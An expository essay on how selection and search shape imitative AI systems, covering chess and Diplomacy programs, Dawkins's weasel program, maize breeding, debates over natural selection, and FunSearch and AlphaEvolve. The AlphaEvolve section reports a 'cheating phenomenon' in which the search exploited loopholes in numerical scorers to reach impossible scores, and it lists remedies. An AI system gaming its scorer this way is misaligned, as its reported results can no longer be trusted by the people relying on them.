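| Chess, Maia1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, Maia1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
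| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

In every row, accuracy rises with a little selection, then falls below its starting value as selection gets stronger. The changes are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Some settings predicted people's moves better than the same network without search and also beat it in more than 90 percent of games in 1,000-game matches.

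The rise probably occurs because strong players look ahead and the imitators mostly don't. Jacob and colleagues report that Maia1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games, where people rely more on intuition. A player might reject a natural-looking move after noticing that it loses a piece, and a short search can help the program reject it too. Consistent with this explanation, search helped more with stronger players, and the best value of c was lower for Maia1900 than for the two weaker models.

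Part of the improvement in strength doesn't need a scorer. The weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they imitate when they strongly favour their most probable moves. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common choice is often better than an individual's, and the program becomes stronger by playing more conventionally.

Jacob and colleagues compared the programs' choices with actual human moves, so their results don't rely on distance from an imitator, a measure Cohen and colleagues had reason to distrust. But 50 playouts with a human-trained scorer is much weaker selection than the kind that produced move 37, so the table is weak evidence of what very strong selection would do. An average can also hide a rare but decisive difference, since a program could match people on 99 moves out of 100 and win because of the remaining one.

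### Newer measurements in chess

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested a chess program called Allie against people, which Jacob and colleagues didn't do with their programs. Allie learned from 91 million human games. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. Its search runs more simulations in positions where a person would think longer, averaging 50 per move.

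Without search, Allie's first choice matched the human's move 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for the Maia models. The search was meant to match the program's strength to its opponents'. In a study of 7,483 games with 2,412 people, the program with this search came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average, across ratings from 1000 to 2600. It also played about evenly with opponents at grandmaster level (about 2500), while the versions without search did considerably worse. Here too, a modest amount of search brought an imitator closer to skilled people, this time in strength.

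*Matilda*, a preprint from July (Carlson 2026), examines the very best players. It took the 16 most probable moves from Maia-3, a newer predictor of human moves, and evaluated them with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. A small network then learned from human games how to adjust the moves' probabilities using those evaluations. For players rated above 3000 in blitz (fast chess), the share of correct predictions rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

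Even at this level, Maia-3's top 16 moves included the player's actual move in 99.7 percent of positions, so the generator mainly lacked elite players' ability to pick the right move from the list. Carlson trained the system to predict people's moves rather than to win, so the result shows how much selection elite players do themselves, not that choosing the move Stockfish rates highest would look human.

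Predictions hardly improved for players rated 2500 to 2800, but this is not evidence that they calculate less, because Carlson supplied engine evaluations only for slower games in that range, about 6 percent of the data. The results above 3000 are less certain because that group has only 105 players. Carlson removed known engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's terms of service, which together made up most of the raw data at that level, but any remaining players who secretly use engines would make elite human play look more like Stockfish's.

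### Diplomacy, where success depends on other people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and often need each other's support. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play without human data can settle on conventions that people don't share. DORA, an earlier program trained this way, was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game with human-like players.

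Jacob and colleagues had already developed a planning method for this game that penalizes divergence from an imitator of human players. If the other players' choices are fixed, the best balance between playing well and staying close to the imitator has the same form as in preference training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting program predicted human actions as accurately as the imitator alone and played substantially better.

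Bakhtin and colleagues extended the method and combined it with self-play to train a program, Diplodocus. When planning, it treats players as a mixture of types, some with a high λ who stay close to human habits and others with a low λ who pursue the score more directly. Diplodocus plays with a low λ. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six people, and all players were anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

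In Diplomacy, the human prior helps a program predict what the other players will do. An original plan can fail because the other players don't understand it well enough to support it. Strong selection for winning can therefore favour familiar conventions, even if the scorer doesn't reward familiarity itself. A strange move can succeed more easily in Go because it doesn't need the opponent's cooperation.

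### How far the lesson extends beyond games

The rise and fall in Jacob and colleagues' table probably has a counterpart in writing and programming. People revise their drafts and test their code, while a model that produces an answer in one pass may imitate the finished work without doing that checking. Moderate selection could then make the result more human by removing errors that a careful person would have caught, though a better imitator has less room for this improvement. Stronger selection could favour solutions that people wouldn't choose.

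A Go program can choose from a list of all legal moves, but a language model's selector has no such list of all possible programs or plans. It depends much more on what the generator proposes, so the argument that selection cannot exceed what the generator can express is stronger for text than for Go. A Go program can also work out exactly which position follows from a move, whereas someone evaluating a business plan has to guess how customers and competitors will react.

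A clear winner also helps correct a bad scorer. Silver attributes AlphaGo Zero's improvement partly to further self-play, in which an unexpected loss shows that the program had misjudged a position. Few real-world tasks provide such frequent and reliable corrections.

Hassabis says that true invention would require something beyond move 37, such as inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. No rule defines an elegant game the way the rules of Go define a win, so a system that selected among newly invented games would need some other scorer, probably one that learned from human taste.

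## Repeated selection and the comparison with evolution

Best-of-n makes all its proposals from the same starting point. In cumulative selection, the system takes the winner of one round, has the generator produce variations on it, scores those and repeats. A programmer who has a language model repeatedly revise the best program so far is using cumulative selection. In biological evolution, the best-known example, each generation varies what the previous one passed on.

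### The weasel program

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how much this matters. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40. Dawkins estimated that his computer would need about 10^30 years to find the line by drawing whole strings at random.

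The program starts with one random string instead, and repeats three steps.

1. It copies the string many times, and each character has a small chance of changing at random.
2. It compares every copy with the target.
3. It keeps the copy that is most like the target and uses it as the parent of the next generation.

One of Dawkins's runs reached the target in 43 generations. If each generation has 100 copies and each character has a 5 percent chance of changing, a run takes roughly 80 generations, so the program scores only about 8,000 strings.

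The toy makes the task easy in several ways. The target is fixed and the scorer contains it, whereas Dawkins warned that evolution has no distant goal. The scorer also gives partial credit, so a string with three correct characters beats a string with two. If it accepted only the complete phrase, all the copies would tie until one was perfect, and the program would again need about 10^40 attempts. Finally, every correct letter helps regardless of the others, whereas a correct step in a computer program or a proof may be worthless until several other steps are in place.

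### How the limit compounds

One round of best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely. To extend this limit to many rounds, we can compare the system with an unselected chain, in which the generator revises the draft once per round and nobody scores the result. Whatever the current draft is, selection makes each possible revision at most n times as likely as in the unselected chain. A particular sequence of k revisions is therefore at most n^k times as likely. Several sequences may lead to the same final text, but adding them up doesn't change the limit:

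P(selected chain ends in x) ≤ n^k × P(unselected chain ends in x)

The limits on KL divergence add up in the same way, to k × [log n − (n − 1)/n]. The table shows what happens when a system divides 20,000 proposals into rounds.

| Rounds | Proposals per round | Limit on how much likelier an output can become | Limit on KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 times | 12.8 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10^8 times | 23.7 |
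| 20 | 1,000 | 10^60 times | 170 |
| 200 | 100 | 10^400 times | 1,043 |

The weasel program illustrates the limit. Without selection, every string remains equally likely however often the characters change, so the target always has a probability of about one in 10^40. With 100 copies per generation, n^k reaches 10^40 after 20 generations. So no scorer could make the program reliably reach the target in far fewer than 20 generations. A typical run takes about four times as long, partly because late generations often contain no improvement.

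Several rounds of selection may find an idea that a single round could not, such as one the generator proposes once in 10^30 attempts. Suppose the idea consists of ten unusual changes, made in order. The generator proposes each change once in 1,000 revisions on average, and each raises the score enough to win its round. With 5,000 revisions per round, ten rounds find all ten changes about 93 percent of the time, using 50,000 proposals in total.

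In each of these rounds, selection still only reweights what the generator produces. But from the second round on, the generator is revising a draft it would rarely have written unaided. So the argument that selection cannot exceed what the generator can express succeeds only if some necessary revision is very improbable even after all the earlier ones have been made.

The limit also gives less assurance than it did for one round, because it compares the result only with the unselected chain. A model that revises its own text 20 times may drift far from its first drafts even without selection.

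### When further rounds add little

A round in which all the revisions tie adds nothing, because the system has to pick at random. Suppose the ten changes in the example improve the score only once all ten are present. Selection then doesn't help with the first nine. If the changes improve the score in pairs, each round has to find a pair with a probability of one in a million. Five rounds of five million proposals would probably be enough, but that is 500 times as many proposals as in the original version. The number of proposals needed therefore depends mostly on the largest jump the generator has to make without improving the score along the way.

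Some improvements also require a temporary drop in performance, as when a programmer has to take apart a working program to rebuild it with a better design. A system that always keeps the highest-scoring version discards the half-rebuilt one.

Loss of variety has a similar effect. If nearly all revisions are the same, the system has little to select from, however many it draws. Keeping several different drafts instead of one winner helps, but it divides the budget among them.

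Repeated selection can also build on the scorer's mistakes. If a program wins a round by exploiting a loophole in the tests, the next round starts from that program, and further revisions may exploit the loophole more.

### A century of selection on maize

Plant breeders have measured how far cumulative selection can go. Their basic tool is the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents can reliably pass on. If a population averages 5 percent oil, the chosen parents average 6 percent and the heritability is 0.4, the offspring should average 5.4 percent. The formula has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues give for imperfect scores, with inherited differences in place of quality and the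 effects of soil and weather in place of error.

The equation covers a single generation, and its terms can change as selection uses up variation. The Illinois Long Term Selection Experiment, which began in 1896 with one population of maize, shows the effect of selection over many generations. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the original kernels contained 4 to 6 percent oil. After 100 generations, the line selected for high oil had reached 20 percent and the line selected for low oil had fallen to 1 percent. Protein started at 8 to 12 percent and went to 32 percent in one line and 4 percent in another. A different programme progressed faster. *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that the Beijing High Oil population went from 4.71 to 15.55 percent oil in 18 cycles.

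*Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* points out that the Illinois breeders brought in no new plants. The number of genes involved is probably most of the explanation. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high and low lines at generation 70, which showed that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content and that none accounted for more than 2 percent of it.

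An invented example shows how a population can move beyond its original range without any new mutations. Suppose 50 genes affect oil content, every plant has two copies of each, and half of all the copies in the population are a high-oil type. The average plant has 50 high-oil copies out of 100, and the best of 1,000 plants has about 66. A plant with all 100 would appear about once in 10^30 plants. But the best plants have their high-oil copies in different genes. Recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes in sexual reproduction, brings these copies together in some of the offspring. After enough generations of selection, the average plant has more high-oil copies than the best plant had at the start. A language model can do something similar when it is given two successful drafts and asked to combine them.

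New mutations may also have contributed in Illinois, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of recombination alone, but it does show that variation can last a long time. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the high lines were still responding after 100 generations, while the low-oil line had reached a plateau near zero, where little oil was left to remove. When breeders reversed the direction of selection at generation 48, values in the low lines quickly began to rise again.

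The result is strong evidence that repeated selection can produce what the original population practically never would. It is weaker evidence that selection produces something strange, because the plants with 20 percent oil are still recognisably maize. Selection pushed one measured quantity far beyond its old range but did not favour a redesign of the rest of the plant.

### Whether selection creates or only filters

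Biologists have argued since Darwin's time about how much credit selection deserves for results like these. *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (Beatty, 2016) traces the early dispute. The geologist Charles Lyell complained that Darwin's theory covered the preservation and destruction of variations but left out the power that made them. Darwin answered by comparing selection to an architect who builds a fine house from stones that have fallen off a cliff. Natural laws give each stone its shape but have nothing to do with its place in the house, and we credit the architect with the result.

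Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist, sided with Lyell in the early 1900s. He called natural selection a sieve that "creates nothing", and he ended his book *Species and Varieties* by remarking that selection may explain the survival of the fittest but not their arrival. Beatty explains that the sieve also stood for the claim that selection reduces the available variation, and that evolution then stops until new mutations arrive. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan supported this claim with breeding experiments that had reached a plateau.

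De Vries's position is the biological version of the reply that selection only reweights, and it exactly describes a single round of best-of-n. The German biologist August Weismann had argued that repeated selection moves the whole range of variation. Japanese breeders had produced cocks with tail feathers six feet long, although no such bird had suddenly appeared in an ordinary flock. In Weismann's account, the breeders always chose the longest feathers, so each generation varied around a higher average than the last.

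This need not contradict the principle that variation arises by chance, although De Vries and Morgan thought it did. Beatty recounts how William Castle bred entirely white and entirely black rats from rats with partly black coats, and at first believed that selection had altered the gene for coat colour. He later accepted that selection on differences at several genes explained the results better. Selection can therefore shift the range of traits that appear without influencing which mutations occur. This kind of variation can run out, as Morgan said, but the Illinois high-oil line suggests that may take more than a century.

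Beatty argues that calling selection creative means two things: that selection starts evolutionary change, and that it is responsible for the variation it later acts on. Darwin's two stories about wolves illustrate what can start the change. In one, fast and slow wolves already exist, and change begins when deer become scarce and the fast wolves do better. In the other, change begins only when a wolf with a new taste in prey appears. A language model that already proposes a strange method once in 100 attempts resembles the first story, because a new scorer is enough to make that method common. If the method appears once in a billion attempts, the scorer can't make it common until the generator happens to produce it.

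The second part of Beatty's essay, *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (2019), follows the debate into the 20th-century synthesis of genetics and Darwin's theory. Leading figures in the synthesis gave selection a creative role, though not always the only one. *Darwin, Darwinism, and the Creativity of Natural Selection* quotes Julian Huxley's view that neither mutation nor selection creates anything important by itself, but "the two in conjunction are creative". Huxley's view describes cumulative selection better than the view that either mutation or selection is creative alone.

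### Sober, Neander and the individual organism

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that natural selection explains why a population consists of well-adapted organisms, but not why any particular organism has its traits. He compared selection to a rule that only children who can read may join a class. The rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why a given child can. His argument, applied to best-of-n, implies that the scorer explains why users receive good programs, while the generator explains why each program contains the lines it does.

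Karen Neander replied that selection at one stage affects what can arise at the next. Suppose a useful organ requires mutation A followed by mutation B, and B occurs once in a million births. If only one animal in each generation carries A, a carrier's offspring will acquire B about once in a million generations. If selection has spread A through a population of a million, this happens about once per generation. Selection makes the combination arise a million times as often without changing the mutation rate. In a chain of revisions, earlier selection likewise explains why the generator was working on the draft that led to the final program, and so why that program was produced.

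Birch (*The negative view of natural selection*, 2012) argues that Sober's argument, as Denis Walsh and Joel Pust later strengthened it, relies on a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation. He says that if the argument were sound, what selection can explain would surprisingly depend on metaphysical claims about whether an individual could have had a different origin. The generate-and-test argument can leave open whether an individual could have, because it concerns how often a kind of solution appears. Birch notes that even on Sober's view, selection may explain why kinds of traits arise in a population.

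### Which improvement turns up first

Work on mutation bias gives de Vries's side a stronger argument. In a 2001 paper, Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus modelled populations in which some beneficial mutations arise more often than others. When such mutations are rare, each one usually spreads or disappears before the next arrives, and its chance of spreading is roughly proportional to its benefit. Suppose mutation A arises four times as often as B, but B is twice as beneficial. Although selection favours B, the population will adopt A first about twice as often, because A arises so much more frequently.

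A generator that imitates people has a strong bias of this kind towards familiar steps. Suppose it proposes a familiar improvement in one revision out of ten, and a better but strange one in one out of 10,000. With 100 revisions per round, almost every round contains the familiar improvement and only about 1 percent contain the strange one. Over 20 rounds, the strange improvement has about an 18 percent chance of appearing at all. With 100,000 revisions per round, it would appear in almost every round.

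For 20 rounds of 100 proposals, the limit n^k is 10^40, so the system could in principle move very far from its starting point, though each step may still be one that people would recognise. Many small rounds tend to stay close to what the generator usually proposes, whereas large rounds are more likely to include rare proposals that could be selected. This version of the reply holds even when the system could reach the strange solution, because a search that keeps finding acceptable familiar improvements may never move towards it.

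### Where a language model differs from mutation

Mutations arise by chance in the sense of Darwin's architect story, since their causes are unrelated to whether they will be useful. A language model's revisions are much better informed. A random change to one character of a working program usually breaks it, but a model trained on many bug fixes and improvements can often propose a sensible change. Program-search systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use language models to generate variants.

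The same knowledge can pull a draft back towards convention. Biological copying is very accurate, so a strange feature with no effect on survival can last for many generations. A language model that rewrites a whole program may replace an unusual feature because most programmers would have written something else. If each revision has a 20 percent chance of removing the feature, the feature has about a 1 percent chance of surviving 20 revisions without selection. A feature that raises the score can survive because the system discards the versions without it. Repeated selection with such a generator would therefore keep the strange features that are useful and remove the others, so the result could look more ordinary than it is.

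The opposite can also happen. Language models tend to continue in the style of their prompt, so a strange draft may make further strange steps more likely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model, the instructions and how much of the draft each revision rewrites.

The generator's parameters stay fixed throughout. Only the prompt changes, because it contains the latest draft. A language model that can't reliably check a long calculation in the first round still can't in the 20th, unless the draft now includes a method that helps. In evolution, by contrast, selection can also act on genes that affect mutation and development, so the way organisms vary can itself evolve.

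The scorer is also more like a plant breeder than like nature, because a person decides what it rewards. That choice can have side effects even when the measurement is accurate. The title of the maize study of transgene activity reports that breeding for an inserted gene's activity also selected for a native gene with the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active.

### Campbell and the critics of blind variation

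The psychologist Donald Campbell applied a similar account to human thought in 1960. In his theory of blind variation and selective retention, people make creative discoveries by trying ideas without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. If he was right, human invention is a form of generate and test, and an artificial system that uses this method differs from human inventors mainly in its generator, its scorer and the number of attempts.

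"Blind" doesn't have to mean random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he had wrongly equated the two in his own earlier defences of the theory. Campbell never required random variation and didn't cite Darwin, and he later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". Simonton now defines the terms with three numbers between 0 and 1. For a given idea, p is the probability that the person thinks of it straight away, u is its usefulness, and v is how well the person knows that usefulness in advance. Then

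creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

The lower v is, the blinder the idea is. Using the quadratic formula is fully sighted and not creative at all, because a mathematician thinks of it immediately and knows that it works. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both measures, so an idea can be partly sighted and partly blind. Simonton gives the example of James Watson's search for how the four bases of DNA pair up. Watson knew that one of four combinations had to fit but not which one, so v was about a quarter.

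Critics object that human ideas are guided by expertise. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three things "blind" can mean when applied to variation, namely undirected, random and unjustified. Kronfeldner concludes that three attempts to reconcile guided thinking with a Darwinian account fail: the first is trivial, the second is conceptually confused and the third lacks evidence. The charge of triviality is a serious problem for Simonton's version, because he includes ignorance of an idea's usefulness in his definition of creativity, which makes creative ideas blind by definition. Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology but maintains that it makes testable predictions.

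Kronfeldner's distinctions are useful for language models even if Campbell's theory is wrong about people. A model's proposals are not random, since some are far more probable than others, and they are not undirected, since they tend towards things that have worked. They can still be unjustified, because the model often can't predict which of them will score best. Selection helps for this reason, since a model that could predict the best proposal could offer it first.

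Defenders of Campbell can answer the point about expertise by citing *The Principle of Blind Variation*, which argues that the knowledge guiding our attempts came from earlier trial and error, whose successes and failures we remember. In a language model, much of that knowledge comes from trial and error that people carried out and wrote down. This knowledge makes the model's revisions efficient where human experience is a good guide. But when a better solution begins with a step that people have learned to regard as a mistake, the same knowledge makes that step less likely than it would be under random mutation, so the system needs more proposals before it tries that step.

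## Language models as the source of variation in program search

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, apply cumulative selection to computer programs, using a language model to write the variations. They are a practical test of the generate-and-test argument because the language model learned from human code, the scorer is often a few lines of arithmetic, and some of the results were new to mathematics.

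### The loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the later of the two systems. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs and scores programs. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
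3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the new program.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database.

In a traditional genetic algorithm, mutation changes symbols at random, and crossover splices together pieces of two parents without regard to their meaning. In AlphaEvolve, a language model's edits replace random mutation. The model sees several programs at once, so it can combine their ideas without a separate crossover step. Selection is still based on scores, which determine the programs included in later prompts. The database also keeps some programs that differ from the current best, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

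*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar loop and notes that the model needs no training on the target problem.

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and uses millions of samples from the model, while AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve probably needs fewer samples partly because its stronger models make better proposals. It can also spend hours scoring one program, and many of its programs carry out large searches of their own.

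### FunSearch and the cap set

FunSearch, published in December 2023, became known for its work on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each point has several coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In dimension 8, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts FunSearch's work among the first results on open problems to come from a language model.

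The language model wrote a short function that gave every point a priority, and a fixed program went through the points in that order, adding each one that didn't complete a line. Such a function can produce the 512-point set. A model that listed the points one by one would have had almost no chance of finding it, because there are more than 10^700 ways to choose 512 points from 6,561.

This weakens the reply that selection cannot find anything the generator cannot express. When the proposals are programs, that limit applies to the programs themselves, and a program that a person might plausibly write can produce an output that no person would have found by hand.

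### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the textbook way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that they don't work recursively on larger matrices. An earlier system had found a recursive method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

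Here too, the language model wrote a search program, not the solution. A method with 48 multiplications corresponds to writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of 48 simple arrays. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that looks for such sums by gradually adjusting numbers, and reached a much better program through 15 mutations. The new program used a variant of the usual optimizer, started from smaller numbers, added random noise in several places, and pushed the numbers increasingly strongly towards integers and half-integers. The evaluation function rounded the numbers so the final method was exact.

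A machine learning engineer would recognise most of these techniques, and one followed a human suggestion in the prompt to look for solutions close to whole numbers. The combination was new. The loop could reach it by keeping useful changes and building on them, so the model never had to propose them all at once.

AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

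Other systems and people have since built on these results or competed with them. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that calculates an upper limit on ω, the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying very large matrices grows with their size. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, report a score of 2.636 on a circle-packing problem, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve and 2.634 for the best human design. The gap between EvoX and AlphaEvolve could come from rounding, because Novikov and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's score as 2.6358.

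### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaEvolve's successes and failures on 67 problems. For most problems the team used "search mode", in which each evolved program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

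The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. It also lowered the upper limit on a constant in the study of autocorrelation, from 1.50992 to 1.5032. Autocorrelation measures how a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself.

Many of AlphaEvolve's failures were attempts to disprove conjectures that may be true, so they reveal little about the system. Problems with known answers are more informative. For the Hausdorff–Young inequality, the best function is the bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed it within two iterations. For the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the obvious candidates are not the best ones. The true constant is about 1.5675, but the system reached only 1.5080 by itself and about 1.533 with hints. One would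 expect this contrast from a generator that favours familiar ideas.

Hints also show how much the search depends on the generator. In one problem, the goal was to find small sets of a certain kind in a plane with q² points. Without help, the system found sets that left out only around q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out nearly that many points, and eventually matched the number. The generator could evidently express such a construction before the hint, but proposed one too rarely for the search to find it. On another problem, AlphaEvolve beat the published record only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction.

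Georgiev and colleagues say that the system always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. This supports the practical form of the reply. All these cases had a powerful scorer, yet a sentence of human advice changed the result more than further selection did.

### Loopholes in the scorers

The clearest loophole appeared in the first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted. They used AlphaEvolve to search for a mathematical function and scored it by numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. The search always ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and received an impossibly high score.

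Suppose, for example, that a scorer estimates the area under a function from its height at 1,000 points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else would appear to have an area of 1, although its true area is 0. A person asked for a good function would be unlikely to offer this one, but a search based only on the score would not reject it.

Other loopholes came from checking a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere, and from using cheap language models in the scorer. The researchers call this a "cheating phenomenon". It is an example of the Goodhart effect, even though the scorer was meant to be exact. The functions produced through such loopholes had no mathematical value, though they are among the strangest outputs of the project.

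Several remedies worked. Georgiev and colleagues could limit candidates to step functions, whose areas a computer can calculate exactly, or use exact fractions, which are slower than ordinary computer arithmetic. For the sphere problem, the scorer accepted tiny overlaps during the search, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby. The work on the exponent ω also used a separate program to certify the final limit with exact fractions. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says more generally that an AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies the result.

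### Whether the results are non-human

A method need not be strange to produce a new result. The 512-point cap set and the 48 multiplications were new by simple counting, but whether they are non-human depends on what one compares.

The evidence on readability is mixed. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival system, criticizes AlphaEvolve for producing matrix coefficients "whose optimality no human can explain". The objection is weak because Novikov and colleagues present 48 multiplications only as an upper bound, and nobody has shown that it is optimal. But some of the objects do look alien. The best function for a second autocorrelation problem has 50,000 steps and is so irregular that it is hard to plot. AlphaEvolve's triangles for a geometry problem overlap in irregular patterns, whereas the best-known human arrangements repeat the same pattern at different scales.

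Irregularity is common when a computer adjusts thousands of numbers, though, and people have used numerical optimization for decades. In the problem behind the function with 50,000 steps, AlphaEvolve first raised the known limit from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based optimization, a standard technique. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It also arrived at gradient-based methods, added some rules of its own, and reached 0.961. People had therefore found the main method independently, though not the function.

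Comparison with published work supports the same conclusion. In one four-dimensional problem, AlphaEvolve's construction was identical to one in a published paper, up to trivial changes, except in a three-dimensional part of the space, where the two were still fairly similar. The researchers hadn't given the system that paper, although the language model may have learned from it in training.

AlphaEvolve sometimes surprised its expert users. For a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew the exact set of values that satisfied an inequality, but AlphaEvolve's examples indicated that the set was slightly larger. After examining the examples closely, they realised that they had overlooked a condition in the problem. Another mathematician later proved two inequalities that they had conjectured from the examples.

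Overall, they judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too long to find. They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights. Most of this work is therefore typical of human mathematics in its methods, although some of the finished objects have atypical properties. Those properties support the generate-and-test argument much more than the methods do.

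### Which part deserves the credit

Researchers measure what each part of such a system contributes by removing it and running the system again, which is called an ablation. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full method with a simpler evolutionary loop and with no evolution, where the model repeatedly receives the same starting program. On a problem of packing 32 circles into a square, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler loop matched the full method but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Showing the model other programs as inspiration helped more than showing it only the current program's ancestors.

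In a stricter test, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, built 12 versions of the loop and compared them with parallel editing, using the same number of tokens for each. In parallel editing, the model repeatedly revises the same starting solution without seeing its earlier attempts. Several versions of the loop beat parallel editing on each of the five tasks, but which versions did so varied by task. Parallel editing usually lost on a route-planning task with 100 cities but usually won at circle packing, so a loop can do worse than one large round of selection.

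Both studies gave the model a starting solution, so neither shows what sampling from scratch would achieve with an equal budget.

The best evidence of how much the language model contributes comes from swapping models. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, and running it many times was the least expensive way to beat the published record, for a few dollars. On the harder problem of sets in a plane, it never found the most elaborate constructions. More selection could make up for a weaker generator on the first problem but apparently not on the second.

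Mixing models sometimes worked better than using only the strongest one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model adds variety, even though its ideas are generally worse.

Outside knowledge also helped. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a component that researches a problem before the model proposes changes. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, evolution using only the model's own knowledge raised the score just from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program appeared in the first generation. With research, the score reached 0.815. Both cases used the same scorer, so the difference came from better proposals.

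### Small improvements and large leaps

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* that the strongest search runs made frequent small improvements rather than depending on rare, brilliant proposals. They tested 15 language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and several small open models, on eight tasks. Two tasks asked for short routes between cities, two for better prompts, two for equations that fit data, and two for rules for packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each task, with 30 generations of 10 proposals per run, for a total of 72,000 proposals.

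A model's best result from 12 direct attempts before evolution helped predict its final score, but the share of generations in which a run beat its own record explained about twice as much of the variation. Novelty, measured as the distance from the nearest earlier solution in the same run, predicted almost nothing, and it helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that already worked.

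Part of this finding follows from arithmetic. All runs on a task begin with the same solutions, and the final score equals the starting score plus all the improvements, so a run that improves more often will usually finish higher. The informative result is that weaker models didn't make up for fewer improvements with larger ones.

Zhang and colleagues also intervened directly, by having a weaker refiner write some of the proposals on three tasks. This model had similar initial ability but was less successful at refining solutions. As its share of proposals rose, results fell steeply on the route and bin-packing tasks, and less consistently on the prompt task. They acknowledge that changing the model may alter more than skill at refinement. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so their exact ranking matters less than the pattern.

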